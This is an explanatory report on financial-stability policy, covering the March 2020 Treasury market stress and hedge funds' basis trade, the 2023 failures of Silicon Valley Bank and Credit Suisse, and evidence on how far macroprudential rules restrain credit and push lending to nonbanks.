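Investors normally buy Treasuries in a panic, and at first they did. The yield on ten-year Treasuries, which falls when their price rises, went from about 1.5% in early February to 0.57% on 9 March. It then rose 0.64 percentage points by 18 March, while share prices were still falling, according to *The Treasury market in spring 2020* (2021), a BIS working paper. That rise in yields reduced the value of a ten-year bond by about 6% in nine days.

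The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) describes a "dash for cash" in which investors sold even their safest assets. At the worst point, traders were offering to buy or sell 93% fewer ten-year Treasuries near the market price than they had on average in February.

The BIS paper attributes the rise in yields to mutual funds, foreign official institutions and hedge funds that urgently needed cash. It rules out two other possible explanations, expected inflation and doubt that the government would repay, as main causes.

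### Who sold

Foreign holders sold almost $300 billion more of Treasuries than they bought in March, a record. Central banks and other official institutions made about a fifth of these net sales, perhaps to support their currencies or supply dollars to local firms. Large sales also came from offshore financial centres, where some hedge funds are legally based, so the figures for foreigners and hedge funds overlap.

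Bond funds sold Treasuries because their investors were withdrawing money. These funds allow withdrawals on any day, but many of the bonds they own rarely trade, so the price of a fund's shares can be out of date. In a falling market the outdated price is too high, which, as with money market funds, rewards investors who leave early. To pay them, a fund sells whatever it can sell most easily, usually Treasuries.

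Many hedge funds were using a strategy called the basis trade. It exploits small gaps between the price of a Treasury and the price of a Treasury future, a contract to deliver such a bond on a later date at a price agreed today. Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, explain the steps. The fund buys the bond, sells the future, and borrows most of the purchase price in the repo market. On the delivery date it hands over the bond, receives the agreed price and repays the loan:

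*profit = futures price − bond price − interest on the repo loan*

Suppose the bond costs $100, the futures price is $100.50 and three months' interest is 40 cents. The profit is 10 cents, a tiny return on $100. But haircuts on Treasuries are typically around 2%, so the fund can borrow $98 and needs only $2 of its own. Its return is then 5% in three months, with leverage of 50. The bond and futures prices must meet on the delivery date, so the profit is almost certain if the fund can keep the trade going until then.

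The danger lies in the weeks before delivery. Suppose a panic pushes the two prices apart and the lender raises the haircut:

| | At the start | In the panic |
|---|---|---|
| Bond price | $100.00 | $99.50 |
| Futures price | $100.50 | $100.80 |
| Haircut | 2% | 3% |
| Largest loan the bond supports | $98.00 | about $96.50 |

The fund has to pay 30 cents of margin on the future and repay about $1.50 of its loan, so it needs about $1.80 in cash, almost as much as it originally invested. If it cannot find the money, it must sell the bond and buy back the future, for a loss of 80 cents, or 40% of its capital. Other funds doing the same will push bond prices down and futures prices up, which widens the gap for those still in the trade. This is the kind of margin spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen had described.

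Margins on Treasury futures rose sharply in March 2020, more than doubling for some maturities, according to The DESK's *Central Banks should backstop hedge funds arbitraging the basis trade*, which summarises a Brookings paper. The FSB estimated that funds unwound almost $90 billion of basis trades during the month and considered the unwinding one likely cause of the market's troubles.

Barth and Kahn, then at the OFR, doubted that the basis trade had made the turmoil worse. If forced sales by basis traders had driven prices down, the bonds most used in the trade should have fallen most in price, but those bonds became more valuable. A longer OFR study, *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect* (2021), also concluded that the unwinding of the trade was probably a result of the stress and not its main cause.

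The trade could still have done much more damage. At its peak, according to the same study, it accounted for more than half of hedge funds' Treasury positions and a quarter of dealers' repo lending. Prompt action by the Federal Reserve seems to have prevented a larger unwinding. In 2020 Barth and Kahn also had no data on repo loans made directly between dealers and hedge funds, the gap the OFR later filled.

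### Dealers and the leverage ratio

All these sellers depended on securities dealers, most of them parts of large banks, to buy their bonds and hold them until other buyers appeared. Dealers absorbed the first sales smoothly, but by mid-March they had little capacity to buy more. They already owned large amounts of securities, and companies were drawing on credit lines from the same banks. Sharp price swings also pushed dealers up to their internal risk limits.

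Some banks and regulators put much of the blame on the leverage ratio. Suppose the example bank, with £6 of capital and £100 of assets, borrows £50 to buy government bonds from panicking sellers. The bonds have a risk weight of zero, so the bank's risk-weighted ratio stays at 10%, but its leverage ratio drops from 6% to 4%. The largest American banking groups needed a leverage ratio of at least 5%. Dealing in Treasuries earns very little per bond, so a bank close to the minimum has good reason to turn sellers away.

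On 1 April 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded Treasuries, along with banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve, from the leverage ratio calculation. If regulators excluded all £70 of the example bank's government bonds, its ratio would be 6/80, or 7.5%. The exclusion expired on 31 March 2021. Canada introduced a similar exclusion.

There is some evidence that dealers lacked balance-sheet room more than cash. On 12 March the Federal Reserve offered up to $1.5 trillion of repo loans, and dealers borrowed only a small part of it. This is consistent with the leverage ratio having constrained them, but also with dealers not wanting to own more bonds while prices were moving so fast. The FSB said only that the leverage ratio may have become binding for some banks.

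The economist Darrell Duffie has emphasised that the amount of Treasuries outstanding had more than tripled since 2007, while dealers' balance sheets had grown much less. On this view, the leverage ratio revealed a limit that the market would have reached anyway. Before 2008 dealers could expand their balance sheets more freely, but they held so little capital that they became a source of panic themselves.

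The timing is also evidence against giving the ratio too large a role. The exclusion came two weeks after yields had peaked, so it cannot have ended the worst of the turmoil, though it probably made dealers more willing to trade in the months that followed. The ratio may well have made them slightly less willing to trade in March, but the sales were so large and sudden that a somewhat looser limit would hardly have been enough. American regulators nevertheless relaxed the requirement permanently in 2025.

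### The rescue

On 15 March the Federal Reserve announced it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, but yields kept rising for three more days. They fell after the Fed increased its purchases on 19 March, and the BIS paper argues that the purchases caused the fall. A fund that had to pay its investors that week needed a buyer immediately, so a promise of future purchases was little help.

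The extra yield that companies paid over government bonds began to fall on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve said it would support the corporate bond market, although it bought nothing there until 12 May. The announcement was enough because it could reassure investors who had cash but were afraid to use it.

The central banks of the G7 countries added $7 trillion of assets to their balance sheets in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman Brothers failed. The FSB thought the stress would very probably have become much worse without this intervention. It also warned of moral hazard, since investors who expect another rescue have less reason to keep enough cash.

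The Brookings paper accepts that central banks will have to step in again and proposes a narrower way to do it. The Federal Reserve would buy Treasuries and sell futures, taking over the hedge funds' side of the basis trade. It could then relieve the sellers without taking on the large interest-rate risk of buying bonds alone. But the promise of such help would make the trade safer for the funds, which might then do more of it.

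### Did banks use their buffers?

Banks had much more capital than in 2008, and the FSB credits this with preventing the fear of bank failures that froze lending in that crisis. Banks also met a rush of companies drawing on their credit lines. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, kept working.

But loan losses never fully tested that capital. Because governments paid wages, supported businesses and guaranteed loans, far fewer borrowers defaulted than would be expected in such a deep recession. Regulators also restricted dividends or share buybacks at many large banks.

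Several authorities released their countercyclical buffers within days. Sweden cut its buffer rate from 2.5% to zero, Britain from 1% to zero, Norway from 2.5% to 1% and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. The Bank of England estimated that its buffer cut could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

In a 2023 study of European banks, Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig found that banks that benefited from a buffer release lent more than other banks. It is hard to tell how much of the extra lending the release caused, because governments were guaranteeing loans in the same months and countries that had a buffer to release may have differed in other ways. In many countries the buffer was too small to matter much, or was zero, as in the United States.

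Most of the capital banks had above their minimum requirements was in other buffers, which authorities did not release. Regulators encouraged banks to use these buffers, but banks were reluctant. In a 2021 study of American data, Berrospide, Gupta and Seay found that banks close to their buffer threshold cut loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4% more per quarter than banks further above it. A 2022 study by Couaillier and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe. Firms that relied on these banks could not fully replace the credit elsewhere, and they cut jobs.

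A bank that dips into a buffer faces limits on payouts and risks looking weak to investors, so banks are reluctant to use their buffers. The Basel Committee reports that countries with a positive neutral rate see this reluctance as one reason to keep more of the total buffer in a form they can release. The Dutch central bank drew on its experience of cutting buffers in March 2020 when it chose its neutral rate of 2%. The FSB (2021) listed how capital buffers work among the issues that needed more attention after the pandemic.

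None of these buffers applied to the bond funds and hedge funds that were selling Treasuries. No American hedge fund or asset manager was under FSOC designation, and the annual stress tests did not model a rush of sales by nonbanks. The tools had made banks strong enough to survive the panic but did not oblige them to buy the bonds everyone else was selling, and central banks bought them instead.

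### Central clearing

In December 2023 the SEC adopted the main US reform, a rule that requires members of a Treasury clearing house to send most of their Treasury trades and repo loans through the clearing house. The clearing house becomes the counterparty to both the buyer and the seller, and collects margin from each.

Central clearing can also free up room on dealers' balance sheets. Suppose a dealer borrows $100 overnight from a money market fund and lends it to a hedge fund, with Treasuries as collateral for both loans. Because the loans are with different parties, the one to the hedge fund adds $100 to the dealer's assets. If both loans go through the clearing house, the dealer owes it $100 and is owed $100 by it, so the two amounts can cancel out on the dealer's balance sheet.

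Clearing should also stop dealers from competing for hedge funds' business with little or no haircut, which would reduce the leverage of the basis trade. But clearing houses raise margins when prices become volatile. In the first quarter of 2020, some derivatives clearing houses more than doubled the initial margin they required, and the FSB found that such calls added to the demand for cash. Higher margins in calm times would make these increases smaller but would not remove them.

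The SEC extended both deadlines by a year, from December 2025 to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales, and from June 2026 to 30 June 2027 for repo. The requirement therefore does not apply to hedge funds' repo borrowing, the part most relevant to the basis trade, until the middle of 2027. On 30 October 2026 the SEC also exempted some transactions between affiliated firms and some repo loans outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *SEC grants Treasury clearing relief for affiliate and overseas repos* (2026).

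### April 2025

The market came under strain again before any of this took effect, and for a few days it looked like a repeat of 2020. After President Trump announced tariffs on most imports on 2 April 2025, ten-year yields first fell below 4%, as they would in an ordinary panic, then rose to about 4.5% by 11 April while the dollar weakened.

The basis trade had become very large by then. Barth and Kahn (2025), in *Hedge funds and the Treasury cash-futures basis trade*, report that the trade has at times exceeded $1 trillion and consistently makes up more than 70% of hedge funds' repo borrowing. Yet the funds did not abandon it on a large scale. In May of that year, Roberto Perli, who manages the Federal Reserve's market operations, said the funds had mainly unwound a different trade, a bet that Treasury yields would fall relative to the rates on interest rate swaps. Trading became more expensive,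 but dealers kept buying and selling, repo lenders kept lending, and the Federal Reserve did not need to make emergency purchases.

The events of April 2025 are reassuring about how the basis trade behaves when funding remains available, but they are weaker evidence about a shock on the scale of 2020, when investors around the world needed cash at once. The president suspended most of the new tariffs on 9 April, a week after announcing them, and the pressure on the market eased over the following days.

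## The bank failures of 2023

In March 2020 banks were the strong part of the financial system. Three years later, after American interest rates had risen faster than at any time since the early 1980s, three American banks collapsed within two months. They were three of the four largest bank failures in the country's history, according to *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023* (Metrick, 2024). In March 2023 the Swiss authorities also arranged an emergency sale of Credit Suisse, a global systemically important bank (G-SIB).

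### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Start-ups raised a great deal of money in 2020 and 2021 and deposited much of it at SVB, which tripled in size. The bank put most of the new money into long-dated bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review it published in April 2023, compares SVB at the end of 2022 with the average for other large banks, excluding the very largest:

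| | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Securities, as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Uninsured deposits, as a share of all deposits | 94% | 41% |
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 10% |

SVB's bonds carried almost no risk of default, since most had government backing. But existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new ones pay more. SVB's main portfolio had a duration of 6.2 years, which means a one-percentage-point rise in rates cut its value by about 6%. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by more than four points in 2022.

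A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can record it at cost. SVB did this with $91 billion of bonds, which by the end of 2022 were worth $15 billion less than the recorded amount, according to ICAEW, an accountants' institute. The bank recorded its other bonds at market value, but it could ignore the losses on them when it calculated its regulatory capital. Counting both losses, with the same tax relief on each, gives a very different picture of its capital:

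| | CET1 capital | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As SVB reported it | $13.7 billion | 12.1% |
| After losses on bonds available for sale | $11.8 billion | 10.4% |
| After losses on bonds held to maturity as well | less than $1 billion | less than 1% |

If depositors had left their money in SVB, the bank could have waited for the bonds to mature and recovered their full value. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each depositor only up to $250,000, so anyone with more than that at SVB had good reason to withdraw their money before the others did.

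On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Many of its customers knew one another or shared the same investors, and the news spread quickly. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, the largest one-day run in American history, according to *Lender of Last Resort* (2025). By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB expected its customers to withdraw more than $100 billion the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. Californian regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

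New York regulators closed Signature Bank two days later. It had $110 billion of assets and many customers in the cryptocurrency business, and about 67% of its deposits were uninsured. First Republic, which had made large low-rate mortgages to wealthy customers, lasted until 1 May. S&P Global calculated that its loans and held-to-maturity bonds came to 110.6% of its deposits, so it had few assets it could sell without a loss. Regulators sold it to JPMorgan Chase, already the highest-scoring G-SIB.

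### Would the earlier rules have stopped it?

Many politicians blamed lighter regulation. A 2018 law had raised the size at which the strictest rules apply automatically, and the Federal Reserve's "tailoring rule" of 2019 then sorted large banks into four categories. SVB was in the category with the lightest requirements. The Federal Reserve worked out what the earlier rules would have required of it:

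| Requirement | Earlier rules | SVB in March 2023 | Would SVB have met the earlier rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | At least 100% | None until late 2023, then a reduced version | No |
| Net stable funding ratio | At least 100% | None until late 2023, then a reduced version | Yes |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Deducted from capital | Ignored | Yes, with a CET1 ratio of 10.4% |
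| Leverage ratio that includes off-balance-sheet commitments | At least 3% | None | Yes |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 | Unknown |
| Bank's own stress test | Twice a year | None | Unknown |
| Resolution plan for the parent company | Yes | None | Unknown |

The liquidity coverage ratio is a bank's liquid assets divided by the net withdrawals expected in a 30-day crisis. The Federal Reserve estimated that SVB's ratio was 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023. To reach 100%, the bank would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February.

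Greg Feldberg of Yale estimated the ratio at 75%. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calculated that it would have been 75% if the rule assumed withdrawals of $70 billion and 101% if it assumed $52 billion.

Both estimates appear in Russo (2023), *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the most detailed case against blaming the tailoring rule. Russo pointed out that depositors withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. Under the liquidity rule, assumed outflows would have been about $71 billion over 30 days, so SVB would have needed a ratio of 200% to pay everyone. Duffie also noted that SVB and Signature each lost more deposits in one day than the rule allowed for, and saw too little capital as the underlying cause.

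Russo, the chief economist for the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, also estimated that raising the ratio from 75% to 100% would have reduced SVB's risk of running out of liquid assets by less than one percentage point. That estimate is less convincing because he assumes that the bank stays solvent. Even in his stress scenario, where deposits vary twice as much as they had since 2001, the run that happened is practically impossible. His model therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a stricter rule would have reduced the chance of such a run.

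The better argument for the earlier rule is that it might have led SVB to sell bonds or raise capital in the year before the run, while its losses were still small. SVB's ratio would have been below 100% in every month from March 2022, and the bank would have had to publish it every quarter. But the $8 billion shortfall was less than 4% of SVB's assets. The bank could also have raised the ratio by replacing mortgage bonds with Treasuries, which the rule counts in full whatever their maturity, and those Treasuries could have lost just as much when rates rose.

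The full rule would have applied to SVB because the bank had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, but SVB might have avoided it by staying below that limit. Under the milder version for banks with less foreign exposure, Nelson's two estimates rise to 107% and 144%, and SVB would have passed on either one.

The earlier capital rules would have made little difference on their own. Under them, SVB would still have had a CET1 ratio of 10.4%, above the required 7%, which includes the conservation buffer. Neither set of rules counted the $15 billion loss on bonds held to maturity. A bank that had to deduct losses on its other bonds would also have had a reason to classify more of them as held to maturity.

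The Federal Reserve's stress test would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling Treasury rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The bank's own tests could have included rising rates, but its managers showed little interest in finding the problem. In April 2022, when their model showed too much interest-rate risk, they changed its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose.

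Only one of the requirements the Federal Reserve could check, the liquidity coverage ratio, would have forced Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) to change its balance sheet, and the change might have been small.

### What the supervisors knew

Kupiec (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Senate banking committee that the 2018 law had nothing to do with SVB's failure. He argued that anyone who read the bank's public regulatory filings could see by early March that it was probably insolvent at market prices, and that supervisors did not need a stress test or liquidity ratio to recognise the danger.

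Supervisors had recognised many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) before it failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Six of them, from November 2021, concerned liquidity, yet supervisors kept rating the bank's liquidity as satisfactory. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which broke a Federal Reserve rule, but supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

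The case resembles the inaction bias that White described, although here the supervisors were dealing with one bank. SVB was still profitable in 2022 and reported plenty of capital, so a severe penalty would have been hard to justify. The team that took over in 2021 hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had just rated satisfactory.

Slow supervision and lighter rules overlap as explanations. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for supervision by its large-bank teams from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

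Both sides had an interest in the answer. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter rules and had been in charge of supervision since July 2022. Russo worked for members of the party that had sponsored the 2018 law. But the review contains much evidence against the Federal Reserve's own staff, which makes its account of the delays more credible. It is harder to judge how much faster the staff would have acted under a different policy, as the review acknowledges.

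The FDIC, Signature's main federal supervisor, was also slow. *Bank Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that supervisors did not substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed. In 2011 the GAO had recommended that regulators consider triggers for mandatory action based on something other than capital, but the regulators never added them. The escalating penalties in the Geneva Report have the same limitation, because they start only when a bank is short of capital, and SVB was not short by its reported ratio.

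### The systemic risk exception

When an American bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. The law allows an exception if the normal method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

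On 12 March 2023 the authorities used this systemic risk exception to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature, but not the shareholders. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against their bonds, counting the bonds at face value instead of their lower market price, so that banks could pay depositors without selling at a loss.

Quartz pointed out that the government had treated neither bank as systemically important until that weekend. SVB was exempt from the strictest rules because Congress and the Federal Reserve had considered banks of its size less dangerous. Within two days of its failure, the government decided that applying the usual limits on deposit insurance to SVB's customers would endanger the whole system.

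Regulators were worried mainly about banks in a similar position. The GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports that on 10 March several other banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to meet withdrawals. Regulators feared that if SVB's customers lost money, uninsured depositors elsewhere might leave too, and businesses might be unable to pay their staff.

In 2023 many banks held bonds they had bought or loans they had made when interest rates were low, and SVB's failure made their depositors look at the losses on those assets. Brunnermeier and colleagues had funds in mind when they described firms that are systemic as part of a herd, but these banks come close to fitting the description. A threshold based on each bank's size could not identify such a group.

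The Geneva formula might have done better, but only in part. SVB's assets grew by an average of 55% a year between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021. In Persaud's example, 25% growth doubles a bank's capital requirement, so on the same scale SVB's requirement would have more than quadrupled. But the maturity factor would have treated most of its bonds as maturing within a day, because the central bank accepts them as collateral, so it would not have captured the mismatch that brought the bank down.

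The rescue may not have been necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) notes that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk by itself, and that other banks might have survived the withdrawals without help. Deposits at smaller banks stopped falling about two weeks after the rescue, which GAO took as a sign that the rescue probably helped. But the emergency loans began at the same time, so nobody can separate their effect from the guarantee's. The guarantee covered only the two failed banks, and it did not save First Republic.

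Protecting the uninsured depositors cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion. By law it must recover this from banks, and it charged the 110 that had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits. In effect, these banks paid after the crisis for a form of systemic risk that no rule had charged them for beforehand. Large depositors may now expect protection at any sizeable bank and take less care in choosing one.

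### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

The failure of Credit Suisse was the first real test of the regime for G-SIBs. The bank's CET1 ratio was about 14% at the end of 2022, well above its requirement. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, blamed the failure on a badly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. Clients lost confidence and withdrew so much money that by mid-March 2023 the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency. According to The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023), the Swiss National Bank admitted that its stress scenarios had assumed an economic shock, which was not what caused the failure.

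Like other G-SIBs, Credit Suisse had a resolution plan, under which the authorities would have wiped out the shareholders and turned bonds into new capital while the bank stayed open. FINMA had given the bank full marks for its planning only months before the crisis, as Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports.

The authorities instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS over a weekend. UBS paid about 3 billion francs, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of any losses UBS made. FINMA cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, even though shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received something. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the cancellation unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

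The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. No country had ever tried such a plan on a bank of this kind, and SVB and Signature had failed only about a week earlier. According to Swissinfo, FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, argued that the plan had still been useful because it gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years earlier.

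Angehrn has a point, since a government with no alternative might have had to give UBS better terms. But authorities who choose public guarantees over the plan in its first real test will find it harder to convince investors that they will use the plan next time. Switzerland also needed a domestic buyer large enough to take over Credit Suisse, and it has no such buyer for UBS.

### New rules in Switzerland and the United States

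The main Swiss reform concerns foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank pays for a subsidiary worth 100 francs with 60 francs of capital and 40 of borrowing. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent loses 100 francs, and 40 of them come out of the capital that protects its other business. Credit Suisse had this weakness, which made it harder to sell foreign businesses at a low price in a crisis.

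The government wanted the parent to fund such holdings entirely with CET1. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90% instead, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). In the example, a 90% requirement would reduce the uncovered loss from 40 francs to 10. A lower-house committee backed the same figure in November by 13 votes to 12, but the full lower house had yet to vote. UBS expects to need about $16 billion of extra capital, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026).

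American regulators have moved to tighten some rules and loosen others. A 2026 proposal that would loosen capital rules overall would also make certain large regional banks count unrealised losses, according to CryptoSlate. If this covers only bonds available for sale, as the rule before 2019 did, it would have left out most of SVB's losses. The FDIC is cutting back its requirements for resolution plans, according to Bautzer's *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (2026). The former Federal Reserve governors Daniel Tarullo and Jeremy Stein and their co-authors want the full liquidity ratio extended to smaller banks, according to American Banker's *Former Fed officials*.

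Congress has also responded to the complaint that supervisors were slow. Under a new law, whenever the authorities use the systemic risk exception, the failed bank's regulator must report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

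## Measured effects of the tools and the movement of risk outside banks

Banks have much more capital than before the 2008 crisis, and limits on mortgages slow household borrowing. Researchers know less about whether the rules have made crises rarer. They have found that some lending and risk move to firms the rules do not cover.

### Bank capital and the 2021 evaluation

The Basel Committee calculated in 2010 that, under the new Basel III definitions, large international banks' CET1 had averaged 5.7% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2009. The Federal Reserve reports that the largest American banks had common equity of 5.5% in early 2009, and that the banks in its 2026 stress test started with 12.8%. Heavy losses had already lowered the 2009 figures, but the Bank of England finds that major British banks' capital ratios have more than tripled since 2007.

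The new level may still be too low for a severe crisis. *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026) cites IMF research which found that capital of 15% to 23% of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed banks' losses in most past crises in advanced economies. The gap between the new level and that range is smaller than it looks, because large banks also have other capital, as well as debt that authorities can convert into shares.

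In 2021 the FSB published an evaluation of its reforms for banks that are "too big to fail", which include the G-SIB surcharges and resolution plans. According to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Financial regulation has proved its worth in the turbulence of recent years*, the FSB found that much stricter capital requirements had made these banks better able to absorb losses without reducing their lending to households and businesses. But it also found that obstacles remained to closing a large bank in an orderly way, and that governments were still supporting failing banks. Both problems appeared two years later in Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse.

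### Effects on credit

The broadest survey of the evidence is an IMF working paper by Araujo and colleagues (2020), *Effects of Macroprudential Policy*, which combines more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, macroprudential measures reduced credit growth, but the size of the effect varied widely between tools. The effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. Tightening a rule had more effect than loosening it.

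Mortgage limits have some of the clearest measured effects. Kuttner and Shim (2016) studied 57 countries over three decades and found that tighter limits on loan repayments relative to income slowed the growth of housing credit. In an earlier version, they estimated the slowdown at 4 to 7 percentage points over the following year. Alam and colleagues (2019), using an IMF database of 134 countries, also found that limits on loans reduced household credit, with a smaller effect on consumption. Each tightening of loan-to-value limits had less effect than the one before.

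Such estimates are probably too high, because journals prefer clear results and researchers may not publish weak ones. Economists led by Simona Malovaná of the Czech National Bank corrected for this bias in two surveys:

| | Mortgage and other borrower limits | Capital requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Over 700 estimates from 34 studies | Over 1,600 estimates from 46 studies |
| Change in the rule | Introducing or tightening a limit | Raising the requirement by one percentage point |
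| Effect on annual credit growth | 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points lower | About 0.7 percentage points lower |

The two effects look similar, but authorities often raise the countercyclical buffer by only a quarter or half a percentage point at a time. An increase of that size would slow credit growth by less than 0.4 percentage points. The effect is small, though restraining booms was only ever a side benefit of the buffer.

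A mortgage limit is harder for a bank to get around than a capital requirement because it rules out the loan itself, however much capital the bank has. A bank can meet part of a higher capital requirement with spare capital it already holds above the minimum. Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital*, found that euro area banks met about half of an increase this way. If regulators raised the example bank's requirement by one percentage point, or £0.60, its capital would rise by only about £0.30.

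### Why the effects are hard to measure

Authorities tend to tighten rules when credit is already growing fast, so comparisons between countries can misstate the rules' effect. Suppose credit in one country would grow by 12% without a mortgage limit but grows by 9% with one, while credit in a country with no limit grows by 4%. Comparing the two countries would make the limit appear to raise credit growth by five percentage points, when it lowers it by three.

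The measured effect of a tool can depend on the method. In Kuttner and Shim's standard regressions, several tools, including loan-to-value limits and property taxes, seemed to slow housing credit. When they used two other methods, only the limit on repayments relative to income still had a significant effect.

The best evidence comes from rules that changed for reasons unrelated to credit. Albertazzi and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the score at which European authorities impose an extra capital buffer. These banks are otherwise similar, so the buffer probably explains the difference in their capital. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used the minimum capital requirements that Britain's Financial Services Authority set for each bank between 1998 and 2007, which ranged from 8% to 23%. The regulator based its decisions mainly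 on a bank's organisation and systems, so these requirements had little to do with how much the bank wanted to lend.

These methods can measure effects on lending or capital, but nobody can count the crises that a rule prevented. The Basel Committee has instead used economic models, most of which estimate the long-run benefit of Basel III at 0.6% to 1.6% of GDP, according to the Bank of Finland Bulletin.

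An estimate of the rules' benefit depends heavily on the cost of a crisis and on how much the rules reduce the chance of one, and both are uncertain. Barr cites an official estimate that a financial crisis costs 20% to 60% of a year's GDP in lost output. If the rules reduced the chance of a crisis from 4% to 2% a year, the benefit would be between 0.4% and 1.2% of GDP a year, before subtracting the cost of more expensive loans. At those rates, a country would expect a crisis every 50 years instead of every 25, so the period since Basel III is far too short to show whether the chance has fallen.

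### The boundary problem

In an appendix to the Geneva Report, Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the boundary problem. An effective rule stops banks from doing something profitable, so their returns fall relative to those of firms the rule doesn't cover. Customers and investors move to those firms, and banks set up their own affiliates outside the rule. Before 2007, for example, banks created separate investment vehicles to own mortgage securities, and many supervisors hardly noticed.

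In a crisis, investors move their money from the unprotected firms back into the protected banks, so the unprotected firms have to sell assets quickly. A boundary between the two can therefore worsen both the boom outside the banks and the crash that follows. Brunnermeier and colleagues accepted that their proposal for higher capital requirements in booms would have this effect.

Britain had gone through such a cycle in the early 1970s. Lightly regulated "fringe banks" did much of the property lending, partly because of controls on the main banks. When the property market collapsed in late 1973, so did the fringe banks, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones. After saving firms outside the regulatory boundary, the authorities extended it in 1979 to cover all banks.

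Lending can move without causing harm. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development, and British regulators were relieved that their own banks had not. The rules are meant to keep the most important firms from failing, and risky loans do less damage when they belong to investors who can afford the losses.

The appendix suggests ways to reduce the problem:

- Design rules to bind only in booms, so that firms have less reason to avoid them the rest of the time.
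- Put the boundary where customers cannot easily cross it, for example by requiring hedge funds to set high minimum investments or restrict withdrawals.
- Regulate an outside firm once its failure would disrupt an important market, but let it escape regulation by shrinking.

The positive neutral rate conflicts with the first suggestion because it also applies in ordinary years, which creates a more lasting incentive to move lending elsewhere.

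### How much lending and risk moved

Aiyar and colleagues measured one such leak. When the British regulator raised a bank's requirement, the bank generally improved its capital ratio by lending less, not by adding capital. British branches of foreign banks were exempt from these requirements, and they lent more. For every 1% reduction in lending growth at the regulated banks, lending growth at the branches rose by 3%. The average branch lent only about a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks:

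*share offset = 3 × 1/15 × 173/104 ≈ one third*

So about two thirds of the reduction remained. The true leakage was probably larger, because the calculation leaves out borrowers who turned to bond markets or other lenders.

Basel III's reciprocity rule now closes much of this gap for the countercyclical buffer, but it does not cover nonbanks. Irani and colleagues (2021) found that American banks short of capital sold shares in large corporate loans to nonbanks.

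Lending can also shift from one type to another within a bank. *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer and the Composition of Bank Lending*, by Auer and Ongena, found that when Switzerland introduced a capital buffer for residential mortgages only, banks increased their business lending faster and charged firms more for it.

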